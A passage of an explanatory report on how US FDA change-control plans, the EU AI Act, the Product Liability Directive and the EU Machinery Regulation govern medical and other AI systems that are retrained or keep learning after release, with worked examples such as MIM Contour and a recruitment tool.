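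The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It compares the original device with a version that has only that change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the combined assessment is necessary. By the company's early account, each change in the update had looked beneficial alone.

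FDA reviews all this before the first update, but normally does not see an individual update's results before its release. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own records. FDA therefore relies on the manufacturer to apply the approved method honestly.

### Who releases an update, and who hears about it

The guidance covers both manual and automatic changes. FDA calls a change automatic, or "continuous learning", if software implements it without a human step. It will consider plans for such changes, but warns that they add complexity and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency early. It also suggests limiting what automatic updates may do. Online learning would need such limits, since nobody could approve each change.

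A "manual" change is any change with a step that requires human input, action, review or a decision. This is a weaker condition than manual release, since a hospital technician might meet it by installing an update without judging whether the update is safe. FDA's general rules on quality management impose a stronger duty. In a letter about the latest version of Contour, FDA (2026) reminds MIM Software that manufacturers must review and approve every change to a device's design and document the approval, whether or not the change needs FDA's review. It is unclear how a company would meet this duty for a device that changed continuously, but it would probably have to treat the limits on those changes as the design and approve the limits.

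Changes can be global, with the same update for every device, or local, with different versions for particular hospitals or patients. For local changes, the plan must describe the conditions that justify them, and the labelling should describe the version at each site. Local versions can fit a hospital's patients better, but a company with 200 hospital versions would need evidence about all 200, and some hospitals might have too few patients to provide it.

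The labelling should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that they know its performance may change. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the labelling to describe the change, the data behind it, the test evidence and the device's current performance. The labelling should not describe planned changes that users do not yet have. These recommendations address much of the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, if doctors read the labelling.

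FDA raises other protections for users only as questions for the manufacturer to consider. It asks whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, whether they can decline the update, and whether the device will show its version number next to each result. It also asks whether there are criteria for rolling back an update, and whether the company will tell patients and doctors about important differences if it reruns earlier patients' data through the new version. FDA does not prescribe the answers, so two authorised plans could give hospitals very different amounts of control.

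### One retrained monitor, two outcomes

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signals of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must show a statistically significant improvement in the false alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

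In the first scenario, the manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model and tests it as the plan describes. False alarms fall and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and documents the change, but does not need a new submission.

In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same false alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but has to make a new submission to do so because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Early warnings might also lead doctors to treat patients who are still stable, so a false warning could result in unnecessary treatment.

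Other examples in the guidance draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for family doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, released only at the relevant hospitals | The same retraining, but judged against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
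| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set minimum | Use with a different dose of the imaging drug, or on patients outside the intended group |

The ventilator example shows that manufacturers are bound by the agreed test method as well as the list of changes. The manufacturer made a change that FDA had agreed to, but could not obtain the reference standard it had promised to use in testing. FDA's earlier review no longer covered the evidence, so the company had to apply again.

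### MIM Contour: a plan for new organs and better data

FDA cleared version 2.0 of Contour ProtégéAI+ with such a plan on 27 March 2026, and GE HealthCare (2026), which sells the software, announced the clearance on 4 June. The software outlines organs before radiotherapy so that clinicians don't have to draw every one by hand. Clinicians must review each outline, and correct it if necessary, before it affects treatment.

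The plan allows five kinds of change:

- new models for CT or MR scans;
- new models for a type of cone-beam CT image from three named radiotherapy systems made by Elekta;
- retraining on better or more varied data;
- retraining with model designs that FDA has already cleared;
- reuse of existing CT models on the Elekta images, after new tests.

A retrained bladder model could therefore reach hospitals without a new submission. A model that outlined tumours would need one, because the product's intended use excludes detecting or outlining lesions. Using cone-beam images from another company's machine would also fall outside the listed changes.

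Each organ must pass at least two of three tests. One uses the *Dice score*, which measures the overlap between the program's outline A and an expert's outline B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. If each outline encloses 100 millilitres and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. For organs new to the program, the plan sets minimum scores of 0.5 for small structures, 0.65 for medium ones and 0.8 for large ones. Small structures get a lower minimum because an error of a millimetre or two affects a larger part of them. The next test measures the distance between the boundaries of the two outlines, which must be below 3 millimetres. In the last test, users rate the outlines from 1 to 5, and the average must be at least 3. A rating of 3 means the outline needs minor corrections but still saves time over drawing it from scratch.

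Version 2.0 went through similar tests before its clearance, and the results show how the two-out-of-three rule works. The optic chiasm, where the nerves from the eyes cross, got an average user rating of only 2.6 but still qualified because it passed the other two tests. Its average Dice score was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for MIM's older method, and the difference could plausibly have been as low as −0.09, just inside the limit of −0.1. A clinician might reasonably give more weight to the poor rating. The rule makes sense if the three tests are imperfect measures of the same quality, but less sense if each detects a different fault.

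The rule for retrained organs also leaves some room for bio-creep. Besides meeting the minimum scores, MIM must show that a retrained model is not meaningfully worse than the *most recently released* model for the same organ. The guidance recommends a comparison with the original model, but the public summary doesn't mention one. The minimum scores should limit any decline, but for existing organs MIM will base the minimum Dice score on "historically published" performance. That minimum will stay fixed if this means the first published results, but it could fall if MIM recalculates it from newer and slightly worse versions.

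MIM must also assess how much correction each model needs in total, and check performance by age, gender, scanner and institution. These checks are useful because the evidence for version 2.0 had gaps. The 189 test images came from seven institutions, all in the United States, and all the brain images came from one of them. MIM advises closer review of results for patients under 40, who make up only a small part of its data.

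MIM will add the test results for each update to its user guides and white papers. When the update is ready, MIM will email customers or have an employee contact them directly, and send release notes on the changes and any cautions, so that they can make "an informed decision about installing the update". This allows much more user intervention than Cursor or ChatGPT did. A hospital can wait, read the notes and try the new version on old scans. But some hospitals may keep using an inferior version for years, and MIM may have to support several versions at once.

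GE HealthCare expects the plan to let it introduce new models and improvements faster. The time saved will depend on the change, since MIM's earlier submissions took from 27 to 231 days.

### Few devices have a plan

By June 2026, more than 1,500 AI devices had received FDA authorisation or clearance, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a search of FDA databases by Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. They found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The FDA granted the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

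The share may be growing. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*, a vendor's page that cites the consultancy Innolitics, puts it at 10.2% of new clearances by 2025. The two figures are compatible because the study's average includes months before the first plan existed.

Dabek and colleagues also found that the records contained a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a testing protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software and 30% contacted users directly, with many using more than one method. Users can easily miss a new paragraph in the instructions, so they may not notice when a device that relies on labelling alone changes.

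Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already been updated under its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients. The model was locked before and after the update.

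None of these sources identifies an authorised device that learns without a release step, though one could exist, since about four of the 43 plans had no public list of changes. *AEGIS* describes AI devices on the market as generally locked, and notes that even changes within an authorised plan require controlled validation. FDA's plans have so far supported occasional retraining, although the guidance would allow more than that.

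Few manufacturers use these plans, and the reason is unclear. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and conclude that there are barriers nobody has yet identified. Some companies may not intend to retrain their models, so a plan would be wasted work. FDA can authorise a device after the manufacturer withdraws an inadequate plan, so other companies may have proposed a plan and given up. The 5.4% figure would not include those attempts.

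### Do locked devices get worse?

The main argument for letting medical AI change is that patients, treatments and equipment change too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on EU law, states that these changes gradually make a static model less accurate. It also says that manufacturers often sell static models because of the cost of reassessment, even if the technology could adapt.

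A locked device can become less useful even if it recognises the disease as well as ever. Suppose that a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that 10% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 90 sick people and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones, so half its alarms are right. If a new vaccine or treatment halves the number of sick patients, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, and only about a third of its alarms are right:

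0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Doctors who had learned to trust the alarm would now be wrong more often, although nobody had changed the program.

In Feng's study of intensive care records, the frozen model's error on one kind of prediction rose slowly, from 0.08 to 0.10 over roughly a decade. A device that depends on a particular scanner or laboratory test could lose accuracy suddenly when a hospital replaces its equipment, while one that measures bones on X-rays might stay accurate for much longer.

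Slow decline in performance is a good reason to update a device every few months or every year, with tests before each release, but a weak reason to use online learning. Locking a device also has a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure, since doctors can learn how the device tends to behave and investigators can reproduce its errors. The change plan keeps most of this benefit because the device stays locked between releases.

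### Are the plans too narrow?

A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that developers of innovative devices often cannot predict what they will need to change. For example, nobody had planned the intensive care monitor's most valuable improvement. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes that the provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

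The narrowness is largely deliberate, because FDA cannot judge in advance whether an unspecified change will be safe. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The permitted changes can still be substantial; MIM's plan, for example, includes whole models for new parts of the body. This is possible because the task is clear and there is a standard way to measure success. Experts can outline an organ that the program has never handled, and the same scores apply.

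A manufacturer that wants to make changes its plan doesn't cover can ask FDA to authorise a revised plan through a new submission. If the device has hardly changed, FDA will focus on the revised plan. The objection is therefore strongest for products whose tasks are hard to define. The Congressional Research Service noted in June 2026 that FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. A medical chatbot can receive almost any question, so its manufacturer would find it much harder to write a complete list of changes and tests.

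### Monitoring after release and the UK recommendations

Tests before release cannot reveal every problem, and *AEGIS* explains that FDA's database of accident reports cannot capture gradual deterioration, because gradual deterioration does not count as a reportable event. If a program's detection rate fell from 90% to 85%, each additional missed case would look like an ordinary error. Someone would have to compare many cases over time to see the decline.

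The FDA expects manufacturers with pre-approved change plans to monitor safety and performance as they make changes. Separate draft guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring plans that could detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In September 2025, the agency also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some people in the debate want the FDA to have such powers, while others consider its existing powers sufficient.

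A British expert commission has made monitoring central to its proposals. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, launched the commission in September 2025 as an advisory body without statutory powers, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. Respondents to such calls usually have a particular interest in the subject, so the figure doesn't measure general opinion.

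The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. They include a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The official announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), describes the aims as protecting patients and helping more of them benefit quickly. The recommendations do not change the law, and the government said it would respond separately.

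A regulator could combine the British and American approaches. FDA's plan specifies which changes a manufacturer may make and how it must test them, while a staged rollout limits how many patients a faulty version can reach. An update would have to pass its planned tests, then go to a few hospitals, and spread to the rest only if the results were good.

The size of each stage matters. Suppose that an update causes a serious error in one patient out of 2,000. The chance that at least one such error occurs among the first 1,000 patients is

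1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.39

or 39%. With 5,000 patients, it is about 92%. Even then, a doctor has to notice the error and connect it with the update. A staged rollout is therefore good at catching common faults but can easily miss rare ones, and a long first stage delays a better version for everyone else.

In *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who writes about medical AI, compares the British proposal to the "L-plates" on a learner's car and doubts that hospitals could carry it out. Yesil argues that continuous monitoring would shift work from developers to hospitals, and that the National Health Service already has outdated computer systems and too few staff. Without dedicated funding, useful tools could remain stuck with provisional approval. This is an opinion rather than a study of hospitals' capacity, but the problem is real because a manufacturer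 cannot calculate how many strokes its program missed unless a hospital supplies the final diagnoses.

Manufacturers could do much of the analysis, since they can combine results from many hospitals and find patterns that a single hospital would miss. The cost to hospitals would then depend on the device. Contour's users already correct its outlines as part of their work, so the software could in principle record how much they change. An increase in corrections after an update would be an early warning, but a decrease would be harder to interpret, because the outlines might have improved or the clinicians become less careful. For a program that looks for strokes or cancer, hospitals would also have to follow up patients it had cleared, which is slower and more expensive. A monitoring duty would have to specify who pays for that follow-up.

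## The EU AI Act: when learning makes a new system

A US manufacturer with an authorised change plan can release certain retrained versions of a medical device without applying again. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to a much wider range of products, including software that ranks job applicants, but no outside body reviews the plan for most of the uses the Act lists. If a change falls outside the plan and is significant enough, the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment.

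### Which systems are high-risk, and who assesses them

The Act's rules on learning systems apply to *high-risk* AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because of its intended use, if that use is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues, who map EU law onto common types of AI agent, class an agent that screens CVs as high-risk. For a coding agent they list only transparency rules and, in some cases, cybersecurity law, so the high-risk rules would not normally apply to a product like Composer.

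A provider can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgement before selling the system. The exception never covers systems that profile people, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that it could be narrower than many providers expect.

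Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must define metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. For seven of the eight listed areas, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For the eighth, biometrics, a provider that has not fully applied official standards needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, which for medical software often involves a notified body too.

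None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July, set their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved machinery to a separate set of rules. Notified bodies must now specify the types of AI they want to assess. Systems that learn from their environment are listed under their own code, so a body could be competent to assess frozen image-recognition software but not a system that learns in use.

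Systems on the market before the starting dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. If the vendor later retrained it, they would have to judge whether its design had changed significantly, with no original assessment to show whether the change had been planned.

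### What each provision requires

Six provisions matter most for a system that learns.

| Provision | Duty it imposes | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(23), substantial modification | Validation of updates, through a new conformity assessment | Whoever makes the change |
| Article 43(4), changes determined in advance | Validation of updates, planned before the first sale | Provider |
| Article 15(4), feedback loops | Validation of updates; redundant checking is optional | Provider |
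| Article 14, human oversight | User intervention; redundant checking for remote biometric identification | Provider designs the controls, deployer supplies the people |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Continued validation while the system is in use | Provider, with information from deployers |
| Article 25, change of role | All the provider's duties | A deployer or other company that modifies the system |

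The Act does not require manual release, in which a named person approves each update. The closest provision is Article 17, which requires the provider's quality system to include procedures for managing modifications and to define the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A provider could probably comply by putting an engineer in charge of an automatic release process.

A *substantial modification* is a change that someone makes after the system goes on the market and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose:

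substantial = unplanned AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed)

The modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if only the existing customer will go on using it.

The word "affected" could cover improvements as well as deterioration. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, uses a narrower test based on whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the AI Act's concept draws on the Blue Guide's older one. The Blue Guide also lets manufacturers reuse tests and documents for aspects that a change does not affect, which could make a second assessment much less work than the first.

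Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The instructions for use must also list these changes, so a deployer can see before buying how the system may change. CERRE reads this exemption as covering online learning, as long as the system stays within the limits set in the risk assessment.

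The provider must be able to show that the system changed only in the ways it planned. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The same reasoning applies to any form of online learning, because a provider that cannot tell how its system has changed cannot show that it planned the change. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, partly to help identify substantial modifications, but the fixed minimum for storing them is six months. A provider would need to keep them much longer to investigate a drift that took two years.

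Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A recruitment tool that learns from the performance of new staff gets no data about the people it rejected, just as an advertising model that trains on clicks gets none about the ads it didn't show. The vendor could reduce this risk by having recruiters interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants. Article 15 also lists backup and fail-safe plans as optional ways to make a system robust, and calls for measures against poisoned training data where appropriate.

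Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These powers cover the system's outputs and operation. For example, a recruiter can reject a shortlist the system produces, but Article 14 gives the employer no right to refuse an update or return to an earlier version.

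For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control if applying it would be disproportionate.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after the sale, under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Deployers must also monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The amending regulation dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for providers of listed systems begin, to publish guidance with a voluntary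 template.

Article 25 makes a deployer the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic system on its own patients' data, in a way the manufacturer had not planned, could take on all the manufacturer's duties for that version. The original provider must cooperate, and the amending regulation specifies that this includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and giving access for tests. It also adds fines for failing to do so. But CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require the hospital to tell the manufacturer about the change. The manufacturer might keep sending updates that it had tested only on the original system.

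### A recruitment tool retrained on last year's applicants

CERRE applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later starts using the software to select existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification, because the software's purpose has changed and nobody validated it on such data.

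Routine retraining is harder to classify. In one variant, the retailer's HR department regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how its performance differs between demographic groups. If the vendor's initial assessment described this retraining and set limits, and the new version stays within them, the change is not substantial. Otherwise, the classification depends on whether the shift affects compliance with the Act's accuracy and bias requirements, and the Act sets no threshold for that.

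A made-up example shows how much depends on the vendor's plan. Before retraining, the tool shortlists 60% of qualified men and 58% of qualified women. Afterwards, it shortlists 63% and 54%. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the overall rate hardly changes, from 59% to 58.5%, but the ratio between the groups falls:

before: 58 / 60 ≈ 0.97

after: 54 / 63 ≈ 0.86

If the vendor's plan allows any ratio above 0.8, the new version counts as a planned change. If the plan sets the limit at 0.9, the new version falls outside it and probably needs a new assessment. The vendor must address bias either way, but because it chooses the limit, the same retrained model could be a routine update for one vendor and a new system for another.

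In this variant the retailer's HR department does the retraining, so a substantial modification would also make the retailer the provider. The retailer would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it had bought from a vendor. It can avoid this by retraining only in the ways the vendor has planned, so it has good reason to read the list of planned changes before signing the contract.

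Someone also has to measure the shift. Comparing men and women is fairly easy, but comparing people by ethnicity or health is harder because EU privacy law gives that data special protection. Providers of high-risk systems already had an exception, and the amending regulation extends it to deployers. Both may process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

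CERRE's other variants are also difficult. The HR department could use the vendor's own settings to lower the shortlist cut-off, which would change who gets an interview without changing the code or training data. It could also use the tool for every job the company advertises, or the vendor could replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

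### A planned update that upsets other systems

In CERRE's example, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Before surgery, System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses for patients with high risk scores from A. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, using tight alarm thresholds for those A rated high-risk and looser ones for low-risk patients to spare nurses false alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and decide when patients can leave.

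A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows A's change plan, so it is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But C's vendor validated C with the old scores. Suppose the old version of A rated almost everyone over 80 as high-risk, while the new version correctly moves the fitter ones to the low-risk class. C now applies its looser thresholds to them, but its vendor set those thresholds using younger patients, who may show clearer signs when they deteriorate. Although nobody has changed B, C or D, C could sound the alarm too late, and D could recommend sending a patient home too early.

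The definition of substantial modification does not fit this case because it concerns a change to a single system. A's change is exempt and C has not changed, so the definition gives neither vendor a reason to reassess C. Other provisions help a little. Under Article 72, providers must analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so A's vendor should find out which systems use its scores. Article 26 requires the hospital to ensure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data. This could include the scores its information system passes from A to C.

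C's vendor may still not hear about the update. The Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but here the hospital connected the systems, and their vendors may have no contract with each other. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That could bring more chains of systems under the Act, but it would not determine who must test this chain, in which all four systems are already high-risk.

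The hospital is best placed to do it, because only it has all four systems and the patients' records. It could run the old and new versions of A on the same recent cases and compare C's alarms before switching. It would need to keep the old version in service for a few weeks. The Act gives it no right to delay an update, so it would have to secure that right in its contract with A's vendor.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

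A/B tests like those of Cursor and OpenAI could be a legal problem for a high-risk system. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. To test a high-risk system in those conditions, a provider needs a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE notes that an A/B test inside an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counted as deployment and the modification was substantial, the provider would need a new conformity assessment before running the test, even though the results might be useful evidence for that assessment.

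General-purpose assistants pose a different problem because they have no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions against. HR staff might use a chatbot to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates' skills, and gradually come to rely on its comparisons. The company would have moved towards a high-risk use without any update to the chatbot or decision by management. CERRE considers it unclear when this would make the company a provider.

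The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to its list of forthcoming guidance, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE reports that these were still in preparation in June 2026. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the related draft on high-risk classification missed its initial February deadline and appeared on 19 May 2026.

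CERRE recommends that the new guidelines include examples of changes that are and are not substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. It also suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation of human oversight. Examples could settle many common cases but would help less with changes that build up slowly. For those, CERRE proposes that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change. Such a check would counter bio-creep if the provider compared the current version with the one it originally assessed.

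### Sensible planning or self-approval?

A provider can avoid many later assessments by describing a wide range of future changes in the first one. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice, and warns that a very strict reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems. Under that reading, the vendor of the recruitment tool might freeze it, as makers of medical AI often do to avoid the cost of reassessment. Planning ahead also benefits safety, because it is easier for the provider to set strict tests and limits before it has seen the results and before customers are waiting for the new version.

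Large providers would gain from a permissive reading. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that its research is independent and that these companies are not responsible for the contents.

The objection is that, for most listed uses, the provider writes the plan, approves it and later judges whether an update fits it. Unlike a US device manufacturer, the vendor of a recruitment tool in the EU does not need outside approval for its plan. It could write that it will retrain the model "as needed to maintain performance" and then treat almost every update as planned. Regulators can demand the documentation and logs, and can act against a system that breaks the rules, but they would probably look closely only after a complaint or an accident.

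Vagueness is a bigger problem here than breadth. MIM's plan for Contour is broad but sets minimum scores. A recruitment vendor could likewise commit to yearly retraining, a fixed set of bias tests, and a comparison with both the original and the latest version. An outside body could review that plan once, before the first sale, without approving every update. This would add some cost at the start but hardly slow later improvements. The Commission already has the power to require notified bodies for the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether the bodies have enough capacity. Using that power for plans that allow a system to keep learning would answer most of the objection.

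### Liability for what a system learns after sale

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, rather than the conformity assessment, provides for compensation when a faulty update injures someone. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. When judging whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning after the product went on the market.

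Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. That defence would be easy to raise for a learning system, because a fault might develop only after months of use. The directive therefore removes the defence if the defect results from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.

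A patient in CERRE's hospital might have a claim if a late alarm led to an injury, though it would be hard to prove which of the four systems was defective. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume a defect or a causal link under certain conditions. An applicant whom the recruitment tool unfairly rejected would have no claim under the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or financial loss alone.

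The directive's new liability rules cover products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. They can also cover a system sold earlier if it is substantially modified after that date, because the directive's preamble treats the modified product as reaching the market at the time of the change. The preamble explicitly includes changes that result from an AI system's continuous learning. If it is unclear whether such a change is substantial, it could therefore also be unclear which liability law applies.

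Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. It is unclear how many will do so in time. A delay would matter to injured people because a directive does not by itself give them rights against a private company. If a country missed the deadline, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a manufacturer might still be able to argue that its system was safe when sold and learned the fault later.

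## EU machinery and medicine factories: limits on safety functions that change themselves

The AI Act lets the vendor of a recruitment tool write and approve its own plan for how the tool will learn. EU rules for industrial sites are stricter where a learning system protects people from harm. From 20 January 2027, machinery manufacturers will need an outside assessment for safety functions that can change themselves, and will have to keep the learning within fixed limits. Draft rules for medicine factories go further and advise against using models that keep learning during operation for any task that directly affects patient safety or product quality.

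### What "self-evolving behaviour" means

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines with moving parts and their safety components, including software. A *safety function* carries out a protective measure, such as stopping a robot when someone comes too close, and its failure could increase a risk.

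If a safety function uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a notified body must assess it before sale, whether the manufacturer sells it as a separate component or builds it into a machine. If it is built into a machine, the body assesses only the learning safety system. A robot that learns to pack boxes faster does not need this assessment if its safety functions do not learn.

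Lawmakers singled out these systems because, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data could make harm considerably more likely and more severe. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out certain programmed functions.

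The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers frozen neural networks, which learn their behaviour in training but cannot learn in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, concludes that it probably does, because the networks' unpredictability comes from training and remains after training stops. Intertek sells assessments of machinery and AI, so it would benefit from this reading. Other parts of the regulation suggest a narrower reading, since they refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour over its life, which would make little sense for a model that never changes.

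The narrow reading would give manufacturers an incentive to freeze their detectors. Devices that detect people are also on a separate list, which lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards covering all the relevant requirements. A manufacturer that froze its detector could therefore avoid a compulsory outside assessment under the narrow reading, but would still need one under Intertek's.

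The European Commission is preparing a guide that could settle the question, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 an expert group endorsed the first four chapters, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity and seat restraints, but that the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission plans to publish the full guide by the end of the year, weeks before the regulation applies.

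### What the control system must do

Under the European Union's requirements for control systems, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, and must set the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its users may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

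Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with some autonomy must also meet three specific requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

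A separate log must track interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload. The log's treatment of changes the machine learns by itself is less clear, because nobody uploads them. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration and show which safety software is installed. These provisions would let a technician find out which version is running, something users of Composer or ChatGPT often could not do.

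The regulation requires the decision data and the five-year log only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give the factory or an injured worker a right to see these records.

### The power to correct a machine at all times

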